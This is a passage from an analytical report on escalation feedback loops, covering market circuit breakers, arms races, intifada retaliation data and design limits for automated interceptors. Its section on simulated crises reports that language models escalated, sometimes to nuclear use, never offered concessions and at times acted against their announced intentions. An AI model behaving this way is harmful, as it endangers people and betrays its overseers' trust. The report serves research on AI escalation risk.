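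Resetting the prices in the Amazon spiral did not change the loop's gain, but a trading halt can lower it, because buy orders build up during the halt and each later sale then moves the price less. The regulators' staff reported that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second halt. The fund's program was still selling when prices recovered, so the recovery did not require the original disturbance to end. This is good evidence that the halt helped, but nobody can know how soon buyers would have returned without it.

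The halt also covered only one market. The most extreme share trades came after it, and the fall did not trigger the circuit breakers that would have stopped trading everywhere. US exchanges soon introduced five-minute pauses for any covered share whose price moved 10 per cent in five minutes.

A limit known in advance can change how traders behave. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) that traders who fear being locked in by a halt will trade earlier, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), using a model in which price swings grow as the market approaches the limit. In the interceptor model, this would be a reaction coefficient that rises just below the threshold meant to stop the exchange.

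China's experience in January 2016 fits this theory. A new rule paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Prices reached both limits on the rule's first day. Three days later, they reached the first limit within 15 minutes of the opening and the second about a minute after trading resumed. The authorities then suspended the rule. Two limits so close together gave traders a strong reason to sell as soon as the first pause ended, though shares might have fallen sharply anyway.

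US experience was better in March 2020, when a 7 per cent fall halted the whole share market on four days. The market did not reach the next limit, 13 per cent, on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed trading, and found no significant magnet effect. The effect of circuit breakers depends on how far the limits are from normal price movements and from each other, and on whether traders expect to be able to trade again soon. The evidence therefore does not support a general verdict for or against them.

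### AI trading agents

Most of these measurements come from programs with fairly narrow rules. Nagaraj and Lee, whose cyber model appeared earlier, also consider financial firms that use AI agents built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model shared by many products. An error in that model would affect all the agents at once, and adding more agents would not spread the risk.

For example, suppose 100 agents each make a serious selling error on one day in 100. If the errors are independent, ten or more agents will make one on the same day about once in 13 million days. If all the errors come from the shared model, all 100 agents will sell together on one day in 100. The average number of errors is the same in both cases.

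Nagaraj and Lee add two ways agents can influence each other. An agent may act because others have acted, which multiplies the original error much as a loop gain does. Agents may also rely on each other more under stress, which makes their behaviour more alike even without a fault in the shared model. These results are theoretical and don't come from records of AI agents trading. Such records would also be hard to interpret, because simultaneous reactions by similar agents could appear in a Hawkes model as one agent triggering another.

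### What carries over to armed forces

| Feature | Automated markets | Opposing automated forces |
|---|---|---|
| Programs can react faster than people | yes | yes |
| Ordinary rules can amplify a disturbance | yes | yes |
| Each side hides its rules from the others | yes | yes |
| One body can halt everyone at once | yes, on a single exchange | no |
| Someone can see every participant's records | yes, the regulator | no |
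| Past events are numerous enough to estimate a gain | yes, millions | no, or only in simulation |
| Some participants profit by opposing the movement | yes, buyers of cheap shares | not reliably |
| Someone can undo the results | often | rarely |

The fund's program mistakenly treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, although some of that volume was a reaction to its own selling. Interceptor software that learns from its rival's launches could make the same mistake if some of those launches are reactions to its own actions. The market's gain also rose as buy orders disappeared, and a military force that has lost its reserves may similarly have to respond more strongly to each new threat.

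The numerical estimates from markets do not apply to hostile forces. A branching ratio of 0.75 for Bitcoin, for example, does not indicate how strongly two interceptor lines would react to each other. The market estimates also come from thousands of participants with different aims, some of whom buy when others sell. Two hostile forces may have no third party with a reason to dampen their reactions to each other.

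Market records are just as hard to match in a military setting. Kirilenko and colleagues could follow both sides of every trade, and researchers still disagree about the branching ratio after analysing millions of price changes. A military analyst would have one side's logs, a partial view of the enemy and data from perhaps a few minutes of contact.

After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 p.m. A halt between two armed forces could prevent further shots, but nobody could undo the damage from those that had already hit.

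## Measuring the loop in conflicts, war games and simulated crises

No regulator collects both sides' logs from a battle, whereas financial exchanges record every trade. To study how strongly hostile parties react to each other, researchers have used military budgets, daily death counts, war games and crises played out by AI models. Deaths in one conflict between people allow a rough estimate of gain and delay, but none of the studies described here measures the gain between two automated forces.

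### Arms budgets

Richardson tested the equations on the military spending of the two alliances that fought the First World War. According to Smith, Richardson treated each alliance as one side, looked at the years from 1908 to 1914, and took the exponential growth of spending as support for the model.

Exponential growth in spending is weak evidence of feedback between the two sides. If the sides are identical, their total spending grows at the rate k − a, so the curve determines only the difference between the coefficients. A growth rate of 0.2 a year is consistent with k = 1.2 and a = 1, which give a loop gain of 1.44, but also with k = 0.5 and a = 0.3, which give 2.8. The same growth could occur if the two countries ignored each other and their own arms industries pushed up their budgets, or if both were arming against a third country. Smith calls this an identification problem.

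Later researchers tried to estimate each country's reaction separately. They had to choose a measure of arms, an exchange rate, how many past years to count, and which other influences to include, such as national income. Smith points out that when such a test fails, nobody can tell whether the model or one of these choices is at fault. Researchers can also keep adjusting the choices until the results match what they already believed.

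India and Pakistan provided better evidence of an action-reaction process than most pairs of countries. Their military spending showed signs of a stable process from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both became nuclear powers. Coefficients measured in 1995 would have been wrong within a few years.

### A simulation built on estimates

Without measured coefficients, a modeller can try many values and see which ones lead to arms races. Wilmes and van Waas (2024), in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, took this approach at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They extended a 1984 computer version of Richardson's equations to two imaginary nations, one dominant and one rising. Each nation estimates the strength of the other's autonomous weapons, decides how large a lead it wants, and orders more weapons if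 it falls short.

Wilmes and van Waas used the model to run 5,000 simulations of 30 years, each with a different combination of uncertain values. They defined an arms race as a rise of more than 50 per cent in a nation's defence spending within five years. About 40 per cent of the runs produced an arms race, and in most of these both nations were racing.

Races tended to occur when both nations were quick to change the lead they wanted. Wilmes and van Waas conclude that longer reaction times could make races less likely. That seems to conflict with the earlier result that a reaction delay cannot stabilise a loop whose gain is above 1, but their definition of a race as a rise of 50 per cent in five years may explain the difference. Such a rise is about 8.4 per cent a year. If a longer delay slows growth from 9 per cent a year to 8, the run no longer counts as a race, although spending is still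 running away.

Capping autonomy so that a human had to approve each action cut the share of runs with races from 40 to 29 per cent. The dominant nation also won a smaller share of the races, 12 per cent instead of 26, which would give it a reason to refuse the cap. When the dominant nation instead obstructed its rival's access to money, scientists and components, only 10 per cent of runs produced a race. But the model leaves out diplomacy, war and the cost of obstruction.

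Wilmes and van Waas took economic output, defence budgets and initial weapon stocks from real data. The delays and the number of people needed to operate each system are estimates. They adjusted the curve for technological progress until its results looked acceptable, and assumed that each nation over- or underestimates its rival by around 25 per cent. In Richardson's equations, that last assumption alone could change the gain almost threefold, from 0.56 times its true value if both sides underestimate to 1.56 times if both overestimate. The 40 per cent figure is therefore a share of the combinations they tried, not the probability of an arms race. Wilmes and van Waas say that prediction was not their purpose.

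### Retaliation in the second intifada

Death counts allow a more direct test because each attack has a date. In *The Cycle of Violence?* (2005), the economists Jaeger and Paserman studied the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. They used records from B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation, which listed the date and circumstances of each death on both sides. In the 1,570 days to 15 January 2005, 988 Israelis and more than 3,200 Palestinians died.

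Jaeger and Paserman measured Israeli action by Palestinian deaths and Palestinian action by Israeli deaths. They predicted each side's deaths on a given day from both sides' deaths over the previous seven days. If past Israeli deaths improve the prediction of Palestinian deaths, after allowing for past Palestinian deaths, economists say that Israeli deaths "Granger-cause" Palestinian deaths. The term refers to prediction and does not prove causation. For example, if an army attacks because it expects violence the next day, its attack could appear to cause that violence.

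Israeli deaths on a given day raised the chance of Palestinian deaths by about 7 percentage points on the next day and 8.5 points on the fourth day. Palestinian deaths had no significant effect on later Israeli deaths. The published version, Jaeger and Paserman (2008), reports the same pattern.

The 2005 draft also gives the turn-taking form of Richardson's stability condition, in which violence spirals upward if the product of the two replies is greater than 1. The draft does not calculate that product for the intifada, but its coefficients allow a rough estimate.

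| | Effect of the side's own losses, summed over seven days | Carry-over of its earlier violence | Long-run reply per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli reply | 0.57 | 0.55 | 1.27 |
| Palestinian reply | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The carry-over matters because a violent day by one side tends to lead to more violent days by the same side. Dividing the first column by 1 minus the second counts those later days as part of the reply. By this measure, about 1.27 additional Palestinian deaths eventually followed each Israeli death, and 0.09 additional Israeli deaths eventually followed each Palestinian death.

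The loop gain is the product of the two, or about 0.11. This figure is imprecise because the Palestinian reply is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the errors in the Palestinian coefficients are independent, the estimated range for the gain is from slightly below zero to about 0.3. The reaction delay is easier to see. Within the seven days that the equations cover, the Israeli reply came after just under five days on average.

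A gain this low fits the course of the uprising, in which violence neither grew without limit nor stopped. A stable loop behaves this way when outside events keep starting new violence. Jaeger and Paserman suggest that Palestinian groups in particular may have attacked for reasons other than revenge or prevention. In Richardson's equations, such attacks belong to the standing term.

### Did both sides retaliate?

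Johannes Haushofer, Anat Biletzki and Nancy Kanwisher concluded that both sides retaliated. One objection was that the overall level of violence shifted during the conflict, which can distort the results of this kind of analysis. In *Reply to Golan et al*, the three researchers answer that their equations included a separate term for each year.

Much the same problem divides researchers over branching ratios in financial markets, where changing conditions can look like a chain of responses. Yearly terms only partly solve it, because violence could change a lot within a year. In Jaeger and Paserman's data, about 1.1 Israelis a day died in the months before Israel's West Bank offensive of March 2002. The rate rose to 1.8 during the offensive and its aftermath, then fell to 0.65 over the following year. Other economists have also found retaliation on both sides after changing the number of past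 days in the equations.

Whether both sides retaliate matters less for stability than the dispute suggests. If they do, both reaction coefficients are positive, but the loop gain can still be below 1, in which case the violence does not spiral. With an Israeli reply of 1.27, the Palestinian reply would have to exceed 0.79 for violence to spiral, almost nine times the estimate from the 2005 draft.

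Deaths are also a narrow measure of what each side did. B'Tselem kept no daily figures for non-fatal injuries, and an attack stopped at a checkpoint counts as zero. Jaeger and Paserman accept that Palestinian groups may have tried harder to retaliate after Israeli attacks but failed because Israel had raised its alert. In that case, the Palestinian reaction was stronger than the death count shows, but Israeli defences kept part of it from feeding back into the loop.

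The response to Israel's attempts to assassinate leaders and militants also depended on whether the target died. Israeli deaths fell by about 0.25 a day over the week after a successful attempt, although extra roadblocks and alertness might explain part of the fall. When an attempt failed, the chance of Israeli deaths on any given day rose by about 8 percentage points.

*Israel, the Palestinian Factions, and the Cycle of Violence*, by Jaeger and Paserman, found that Palestinian deaths followed attacks claimed by groups linked to Fatah, then the ruling party, but found no similar relationship for attacks claimed by Hamas or Islamic Jihad. A model with one reaction coefficient for each side averages over such differences in Israel's response.

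Newer forecasting methods do not separate the two sides' reactions either. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) presents a model that predicts deaths in conflicts around the world. For Israel, Lebanon and Syria, the model relies heavily on recent violence and on violence in neighbouring areas. The paper presents this as a sign of repeated escalation cycles, but recent violence would also help a forecast if only one side were reacting, or if a long offensive continued.

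### What people do when they lose a drone

In a war game, researchers can present players with the same crisis and change one detail. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used games, surveys and discussions to compare how militaries respond to losing a drone and to losing a crewed aircraft in similar circumstances. According to a paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, they tended to retaliate more mildly after losing a drone. If so, replacing crewed aircraft with drones would lower the reply ratio.

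The paper argues that drones are still destabilising, because commanders take more risks when no crew can die. The Forge's objection mainly concerns how many chains of replies begin, while Lin-Greenberg's result concerns their length. If drones cut each side's reply ratio from 0.8 to 0.4, the average chain shrinks from five events to 1.7, and commanders would have to start three times as many incidents to cancel that benefit.

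The examples in The Forge show how much a human reply can vary. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a strike and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States instead attacked Iranian radar and missile batteries with cyberweapons, which a model that counted only missiles would not record as a reply.

In February 2018, by contrast, the loss of a drone led to a longer exchange. Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the airbase it was launched from. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli F-16s, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange continued until Russia intervened. Each reply went further than the last, as in a runaway, but leaders chose the main steps and Russia had time to step in.

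In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) at RAND used a war game to study deterrence between forces that rely on AI. They recommend that militaries evaluate new systems, and new ways of using them, for their potential to cause escalation, and they call for games with more scenarios. A war game can reveal a path to escalation that planners had missed, but human players make too few decisions in one game for a reliable estimate of the reaction coefficient.

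### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, can play the same crisis many times at little cost. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model, chose from 27 actions on each of 14 simulated days. All five models escalated in some form, most of them even in games that began without a conflict. In rare cases, models used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old.

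In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each one a number between −95 and 1,000 for the analysis, but showed the models only the descriptions.

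Twelve of the games had a deadline, after which the side that was behind would lose. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. Without a deadline it was cautious, and opponents learned that they could escalate against it safely. Its median peak on Payne's scale was 175, a level of nuclear posturing. With a deadline, the median rose to 900, beyond the threat of a strategic nuclear strike, and GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in every game. On the final turn of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint and predicted a conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign.

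Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Even so, a reaction coefficient measured in the open-ended games would have been badly wrong for the games with deadlines. Payne concludes that safety tests need to vary the time available as well as the scenario and the opponent.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. Models did sometimes reduce the violence, but the mildest action that any of them took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

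Threats seldom made an opponent back down. In the 268 cases where one side took an action at the nuclear level and Payne could observe what followed, the opponent de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. When the action was at or above the use of tactical nuclear weapons, the figure fell to 18 per cent. Payne reads this as evidence that threats mostly provoked counter-escalation, as the spiral model predicts. Establishing that would require comparing these percentages with how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

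### Is there a reply ratio in these games?

The main results of both experiments measure how far the models escalated and do not include a reply ratio. Such a ratio would be hard to interpret on Payne's scale. Nuclear signalling starts at 125 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, but using the weapons is not 3.6 times as escalatory as signalling. Alert levels have the same problem. The rules of the game fix the delay at one turn, so it is not a measurement.

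In Payne's open-ended games, Claude's predictions missed the opponent's actual move by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 also underestimated aggression by 43 points on average. These errors in forecasting a choice differ from sensing errors, such as a radar miscounting interceptors.

Accidents built into the games could support a better estimate. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and disclosed the change only to that model. This happened in 86 per cent of the games and caused both of the all-out nuclear wars that GPT-5.2 started, while Gemini started the only deliberate one.

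Neither side chooses a random accident, so comparing the opponent's next move after an accident with its moves in similar positions without one would show how much of the reply the accident caused. The intifada data don't allow such a clean comparison. Eighteen games with accidents are too few for a precise answer, but Payne has published the code and full results, so other researchers could run more games and measure the response directly. Their results would describe language models choosing policies turn by turn, which is very different from interceptor software responding in fractions of a second.

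### Incidents with automated weapons

Real incidents provide evidence about errors, but much less about how opposing automated systems reply to each other. During the 1991 Gulf War, the automatic gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse a missile's radar, and some of its rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri. The mistake did not start an exchange because both ships belonged to the US Navy, but it could have if the Missouri had been an enemy ship with weapons programmed to return fire. A DefenceTalk summary of the RAND report suggests studying past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly forces or civilians, because they may show how more advanced systems could fail.

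Three years earlier, the crew of USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the automated Aegis combat system, had shot down an Iranian airliner they mistook for an attacking fighter. All 290 people on board died. The United States called it an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate. The airliner was unarmed, and Iran responded with speeches and lasting hostility rather than immediate fire.

The war in Ukraine has since brought weapons that steer themselves to a target. On 6 July 2026, AI software guided Russian drones towards Zaporizhzhia, out of reach of their operators. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, reports that developers had trained the drones to attack fuel canisters, which the drones had identified near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett describes this as the first reported use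 of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

Only one side used automation in the Zaporizhzhia attack. Automated interceptors launched against such drones would complete the loop only if the drones' software responded to them, for example by calling in more drones or attacking the launchers.

In each of these incidents, either people chose the replies or the party under fire could not reply automatically. The absence of a runaway between two automated forces is therefore weak evidence that such forces are stable together.

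A record of harmless false alarms between two automated forces would have to be fairly long to be reassuring. For the runaway interceptor pair, whose loop gain is 1.44, it would take eight harmless false alarms in a row for the chance of such a run to fall below 5 per cent. If the gain were 1.1, it would take 32.

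## Turning the thresholds into design limits

Nobody has measured the gain between two automated forces, so a designer has to set limits knowing only their own force's half of the loop. Intelligence officers may be able to put an upper bound on the rival's response, for instance that the rival never launches more than three drones for every two it detects. If that bound is right, the designer can use it to guarantee against runaway. But the designer then has to weaken the force's own replies enough to offset the strongest response the bound allows, even if the rival's real response is much milder.

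### What one side can guarantee

The small-gain theorem, a standard result in control engineering, covers two systems that respond to each other. If each is stable by itself and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop they form is stable too. Gain here means the largest ratio of response to stimulus, over every stimulus the system could receive.

For launches, the proof is short. Suppose the first side makes d launches that nothing provoked, plus at most p for each launch by its rival. The rival makes at most q launches for each one by the first side, and none unprovoked. If X and Y are the two sides' total launches up to any moment, then:

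X ≤ d + pY

Y ≤ qX

Putting the second line into the first gives X ≤ d/(1 − pq), provided pq is below 1. If p is 0.5 and q is 1.5, one mistaken launch can lead to at most four launches by the side that made it and six by its rival.

The bound holds as long as neither side exceeds its ratio, even if either side replies late, in bursts, or by rules that change from minute to minute. This test requires only an upper limit on the rival's coefficients, while Richardson's condition requires their actual values.

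However, the ratio has to stay within its limit at every level of activity. In the version of the interceptor lines with a steeper response above ten, the product of the two reply ratios is 0.64 at rest. But when a rival has 36 interceptors in the air, a line eventually keeps 39 in the air beyond its patrol, or about 1.09 for each of the rival's. The product at that level is 1.18, so the pair fails. The two learning lines that swapped settings every second fail by much more, because each has a ratio of 3 half the time, and the product of those ratios is 9.

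A pair can fail the test and still be stable. The theorem ignores the direction of a response, so a pair fails if one side sends 2.4 units for each unit the other sends, and the other withdraws 0.6 units in response to each of those, because the product, 1.44, exceeds 1. That pair is stable as long as both sides have fairly fresh information. A designer who doesn't know how old the rival's information is should probably treat the pair as unstable.

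Sometimes even the ratio is unknown, and satellites show only the number of launchers. A rival with 40 launchers might fire all 40 in answer to a single launch. The first side would then have to keep p below 1/40, which in practice means not replying automatically to small numbers of launches.

### Limits on numbers

The models lead to six limits. The table gives each one with a figure for the interceptor lines.

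| Limit | Formula | Example | Can one side adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply size | p below 1/q | below 0.67 against a rival that sends 1.5 for 1 | yes |
| Weapons released | ceiling below the tipping point | 14 in the air | yes |
| Exchanges without approval | at most ln M/ln G, for growth of up to M times | 6 round trips | yes |
| Stand-down time T | kT below 1 for a matched pair; aT at most ½ for one side | 75 seconds; 30 seconds | partly |
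| Confirmation before lethal fire | false-alarm rates of the two sensors × clearing time, below the tolerable rate | 125 false alarms a year from each sensor | yes |
| Distance between forces | speed × time needed to respond | 4 km for a slow drone | partly |

A reply ratio just under 0.67 would be a poor choice, because at 0.66 one mistaken launch could still lead to a hundred launches by the side that made it. The most it could lead to is four at a ratio of 0.5 and two at 0.33. The setting must also account for sensing errors. If the radar may overcount by 25 per cent, software that aims for a true ratio of 0.5 must use a setting of 0.4.

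A side with a ratio of 0.5 is at a military disadvantage because it answers 30 drones with 15. A rival that learns the ratio can plan a raid around it. Short-range guns that hit only incoming drones can make up part of the shortfall, because the rival's software may not respond to the guns.

A ceiling on weapons released protects a side whose estimate of its rival is wrong. The lines with the steeper response above ten can settle at 5 interceptors each or at 40 each, with a tipping point at 15. If only the first side adopts a ceiling of 14, its rival settles at 13.8 interceptors at worst. The first side's rule then calls for 13.6, slightly fewer than it has, so both lines drift back to 5. With a ceiling of 16, the rule calls for more than 16, and both lines stay at about 16.

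In the straight-line runaway, where k and l are 1.2, a ceiling on one side also limits its rival. If the first side never has more than 20 interceptors in the air, the rival levels off at 1 + 1.2 × 20, or 25. The drawback is that a real attack by 40 drones would meet only 20 interceptors, or only 14 under the lower ceiling.

The third limit caps the number of round trips before a person has to approve more. After N round trips, a disturbance has grown by a factor of Gᴺ. To keep it below ten times its original size with a gain of 1.44, N can be at most ln 10/ln 1.44, or about 6.3, which allows six full round trips. By then, a side that made one mistaken launch has made about 27 launches in total, including the mistaken one. A cap of three round trips would limit that total to seven or eight.

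If the officer doesn't answer, the software has to treat this as a refusal, because otherwise the cap only delays the exchange. A program also can't be certain which enemy launches are replies, so a practical cap counts the program's own automatic launches over a set period. This gives the rival a reason to use up the allowance with cheap decoys. If an officer then takes 20 seconds to decide and the rival launches one drone a second, 20 drones are on their way before the defence resumes. A known threshold may also encourage somebody to act just before it is reached, as with circuit breakers in markets.

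### Limits on time

For two identical lines, no proportional recall rule works once kT reaches 1. This sets the outermost limit on T, which has to stay below 75 seconds when k is 0.8 per minute and below 50 seconds when k is 1.2 per minute.

A side that acts alone needs a stricter limit, which follows from how late recalls affect its replies. Suppose the rival's numbers swing up and down at ω radians per minute. The first side's numbers then swing too, and the ratio of its swing to the rival's is:

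k / √(a² + ω² − 2aω sin ωT)

For positive ω and T, sin ωT never exceeds ωT, so the expression under the root is at least a² + ω²(1 − 2aT). If aT is at most ½, this is at least a², and the ratio can't exceed k/a at any rhythm. The first side can then use k/a in the small-gain test as if its recalls were immediate. If a is 1 per minute, this requires recalls to take effect within 30 seconds.

One side can only partly control stability, because the rival's recall delay also matters. When both original lines recall late, the pair becomes unstable at a delay of 64 seconds. If the first side recalls immediately, the pair stays stable until the rival's delay reaches 108 seconds.

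Thirty seconds gives an officer little time to approve each recall, so the stand-down would have to be automatic, with the officer able to override it. An enemy could exploit this by sending a wave of drones, turning it back, and attacking while the interceptors are landing.

Confirmation before lethal fire uses up warning time, and it limits how often the sensors can give false alarms. Suppose a side will tolerate one confirmed false alarm in a century and takes 20 seconds to clear each alarm. If its two sensors give false alarms independently and at the same rate, each can give about 125 a year. Errors that fool both sensors at once would have to be extremely rare, because even one in every 12,500 false alarms would use up the whole allowance.

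Distance provides the time that these other limits require. If confirmation takes 20 seconds, an interceptor needs 30 seconds to climb and an officer needs 30 seconds to approve the shot, the defender needs 80 seconds of warning. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 4 km in that time, and a missile at 300 metres per second covers 24 km. A state can pull back its launchers unilaterally, but it gives up cover for the ground in between, and the rival may move forward.

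Moving the launchers back can also backfire. If they move back 4 km but the patrols still fly to the border, each recalled drone must fly 4 km further. If the rival keeps treating a drone as a threat until it lands, the extra distance adds 80 seconds to the stand-down time, and that delay alone exceeds the 30-second limit.

### Checking one line from start to finish

Suppose engineers on the first side check the original interceptor software. Its reaction coefficient k is 0.8 per minute and its recall rate a is 1 per minute. The radar may overcount by up to 25 per cent. Recalls take 45 seconds to have an effect because an officer approves each one. Intelligence officers think the rival never sends more than 1.5 interceptors for each one it detects, whether the number detected changes quickly or slowly.

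The engineers start with the worst reply ratio, which is 0.8 × 1.25, or 1.0, with the overcount. Next they allow for the late recalls. The 45-second delay makes aT equal to 0.75, which is over the limit of ½, so they have to work out the square-root formula for a range of periods. The reply peaks at 1.37 times k/a, when the rival's numbers swing with a period of about four and a half minutes. Multiplying by the rival's 1.5 gives a worst-case loop gain of 2.06, so the software fails.

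| | Original software | Smaller replies | Smaller replies and automatic recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| k in the software, per minute | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reply ratio with a 25 per cent overcount | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recall delay | 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Amplification from late recalls | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1 |
| Rival's largest reply ratio | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Worst-case loop gain | 2.06 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
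| Result | fails | fails | passes |

With k halved, the design still fails by 3 per cent because an officer has to approve recalls, even though the reply ratio is well below 0.67. Once the engineers make recalls automatic and cut the delay to 15 seconds, the worst-case gain is 0.75.

They also need to know where activity would settle, so that a ceiling doesn't interfere with ordinary patrols. If the first side patrols at one launch a minute and the rival at no more than two, the first side would settle at no more than (1 + 0.5 × 2)/(1 − 0.75), or 8 interceptors, and the rival at no more than 14. A ceiling of 12 for the first side, with an officer's approval required to exceed it, would leave a margin of 4 interceptors.

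The ceiling matters if the intelligence about the rival is wrong. Suppose the rival actually sends 2.5 units for each one the first side sends. The worst-case gain is then 1.25, and without a ceiling both forces would keep growing, but a disturbance takes about five minutes to double, so an officer has time to notice. The ceiling stops the first side at 12, and the rival then stops at 2 + 2.5 × 12, or 32.

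The repaired line is much weaker in a real attack. Against 30 drones, the original software would eventually have kept 25 interceptors in the air, while the new software keeps up at most 12. If the defence needs one interceptor for each attacker, guns or some other weapon outside the loop have to deal with the other 18.

If the rival's software is identical to the original, with accurate radars and the same 45-second recalls, the pair was already stable, with a gain of 0.64 and a delay under 64 seconds. A commander could reasonably object that the first side has halved its response to rule out a danger that may never have existed. The best answer is that the commander can't show the danger is absent either, at least while the rival keeps its rules secret.

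### Why states might not adopt the limits

Stability depends only on the product of the two sides' response ratios, so it doesn't determine how they share the restraint. If one state promises never to exceed a ratio of 0.6, its rival can go up to about 1.66 without making the exchange unstable. The rival can then send more than it receives in every exchange and rely on the other side's restraint. If both sides try this and send 1.5 units for each one they receive, the loop gain is 2.25, which is above the stability limit of 1.

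The two sides can split the burden fairly simply if each sends less than it receives. The product is then below 1 whatever the exact figures, and neither side has to reveal its own. But a promise to do this is useful only if the rival can check it, and software is hard to check. Horowitz points out that a system's level of autonomy is not directly observable. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, only doctrine and policy keep some weapons from running fully autonomously. An inspector would find the same hardware in such a weapon whether or not its owner meant to keep the promise.

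Inspectors can count launchers, measure their distance from the border and time their reloading, so ceilings and distances are the easiest limits to verify. Inspectors could also estimate a reply ratio by observing launches. If replies follow a Poisson distribution and each can be matched to the launch that caused it, about 80 launches are enough to distinguish a ratio of 0.6 from one of 0.8. At each line's resting rate of five launches a minute, that takes about a quarter of an hour. But this estimates the ratio in calm conditions, and a single command could raise it in a crisis.

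States could disclose more, but Horowitz notes that sharing information might reveal capabilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable and so more effective. The easiest measures may be ones that improve safety without improving performance, as permissive action links do for nuclear weapons by locking them against unauthorized use, though Horowitz says it is unclear how this would work technically for AI. Even at home, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies its policy to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

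In a June 2026 letter to the US defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could also manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents on purpose, for example so that an ally would withdraw American access to its bases. In the model, such an adversary adds false alarms, and a low loop gain makes each one less useful to it. One false launch becomes four by the same side with a gain of 0.75, but only about 1.5 with a gain of 0.32.

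Nobody can halt both forces at once, so two sides that wanted a joint pause would each have to stop their own force. Suppose both runaway lines agree to stop launching when their radars count 60 interceptors in total, but one radar reads 10 per cent low. When the other side stops, the low radar shows only 54. Recalls then bring the total down, so the reading never reaches 60 and the side using that radar never stops. This would look like cheating to the side that had stopped. An agreement could require each side to stop as soon as it detected that the other had, but an enemy could stop briefly, wait for its rival to follow, and attack.

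A company that supplied software to both sides couldn't intervene either. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs US agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can disable an AI system the military depends on. This is a sensible precaution for one state, but it removes one of the few outsiders that might have been able to stop an exchange.

### What existing rules require

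The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon updated it in January 2023. The directive requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Gallego's summary of the 2023 version adds that weapons must work as intended, stay within geographic limits, allow termination and resist manipulation.

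Several of these requirements support the design limits. Geographic limits can keep forces apart, and any stand-down requires the ability to terminate an engagement. But a system that an operator can stop in two minutes meets the termination requirement as well as one that stops in two seconds, and only the two-second system is safe for the interceptor lines. "Appropriate" human judgment could mean approving launches, recalls or both, and these have very different effects on stability.

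The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, though cyberattacks and unarmed drones can both be part of the feedback loop. For example, the United States responded with a cyberattack after Iran shot down a Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone. An analyst modeling the loop would have to include both.

On 5 June 2026, NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* still described the update as an opportunity the Pentagon could take, and it is unclear whether a new version followed. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any change to the directive within 30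 days and to explain it.

NSPM-11 calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It sets many deadlines for officials but no time limit for the correction to work. Its provisions on testing may be the most promising for this problem. They order standard methods for evaluating AI in national security and plan for a test range. Engineers could use such a range to test opposing systems together, though they would have to guess how the adversary's system behaves.

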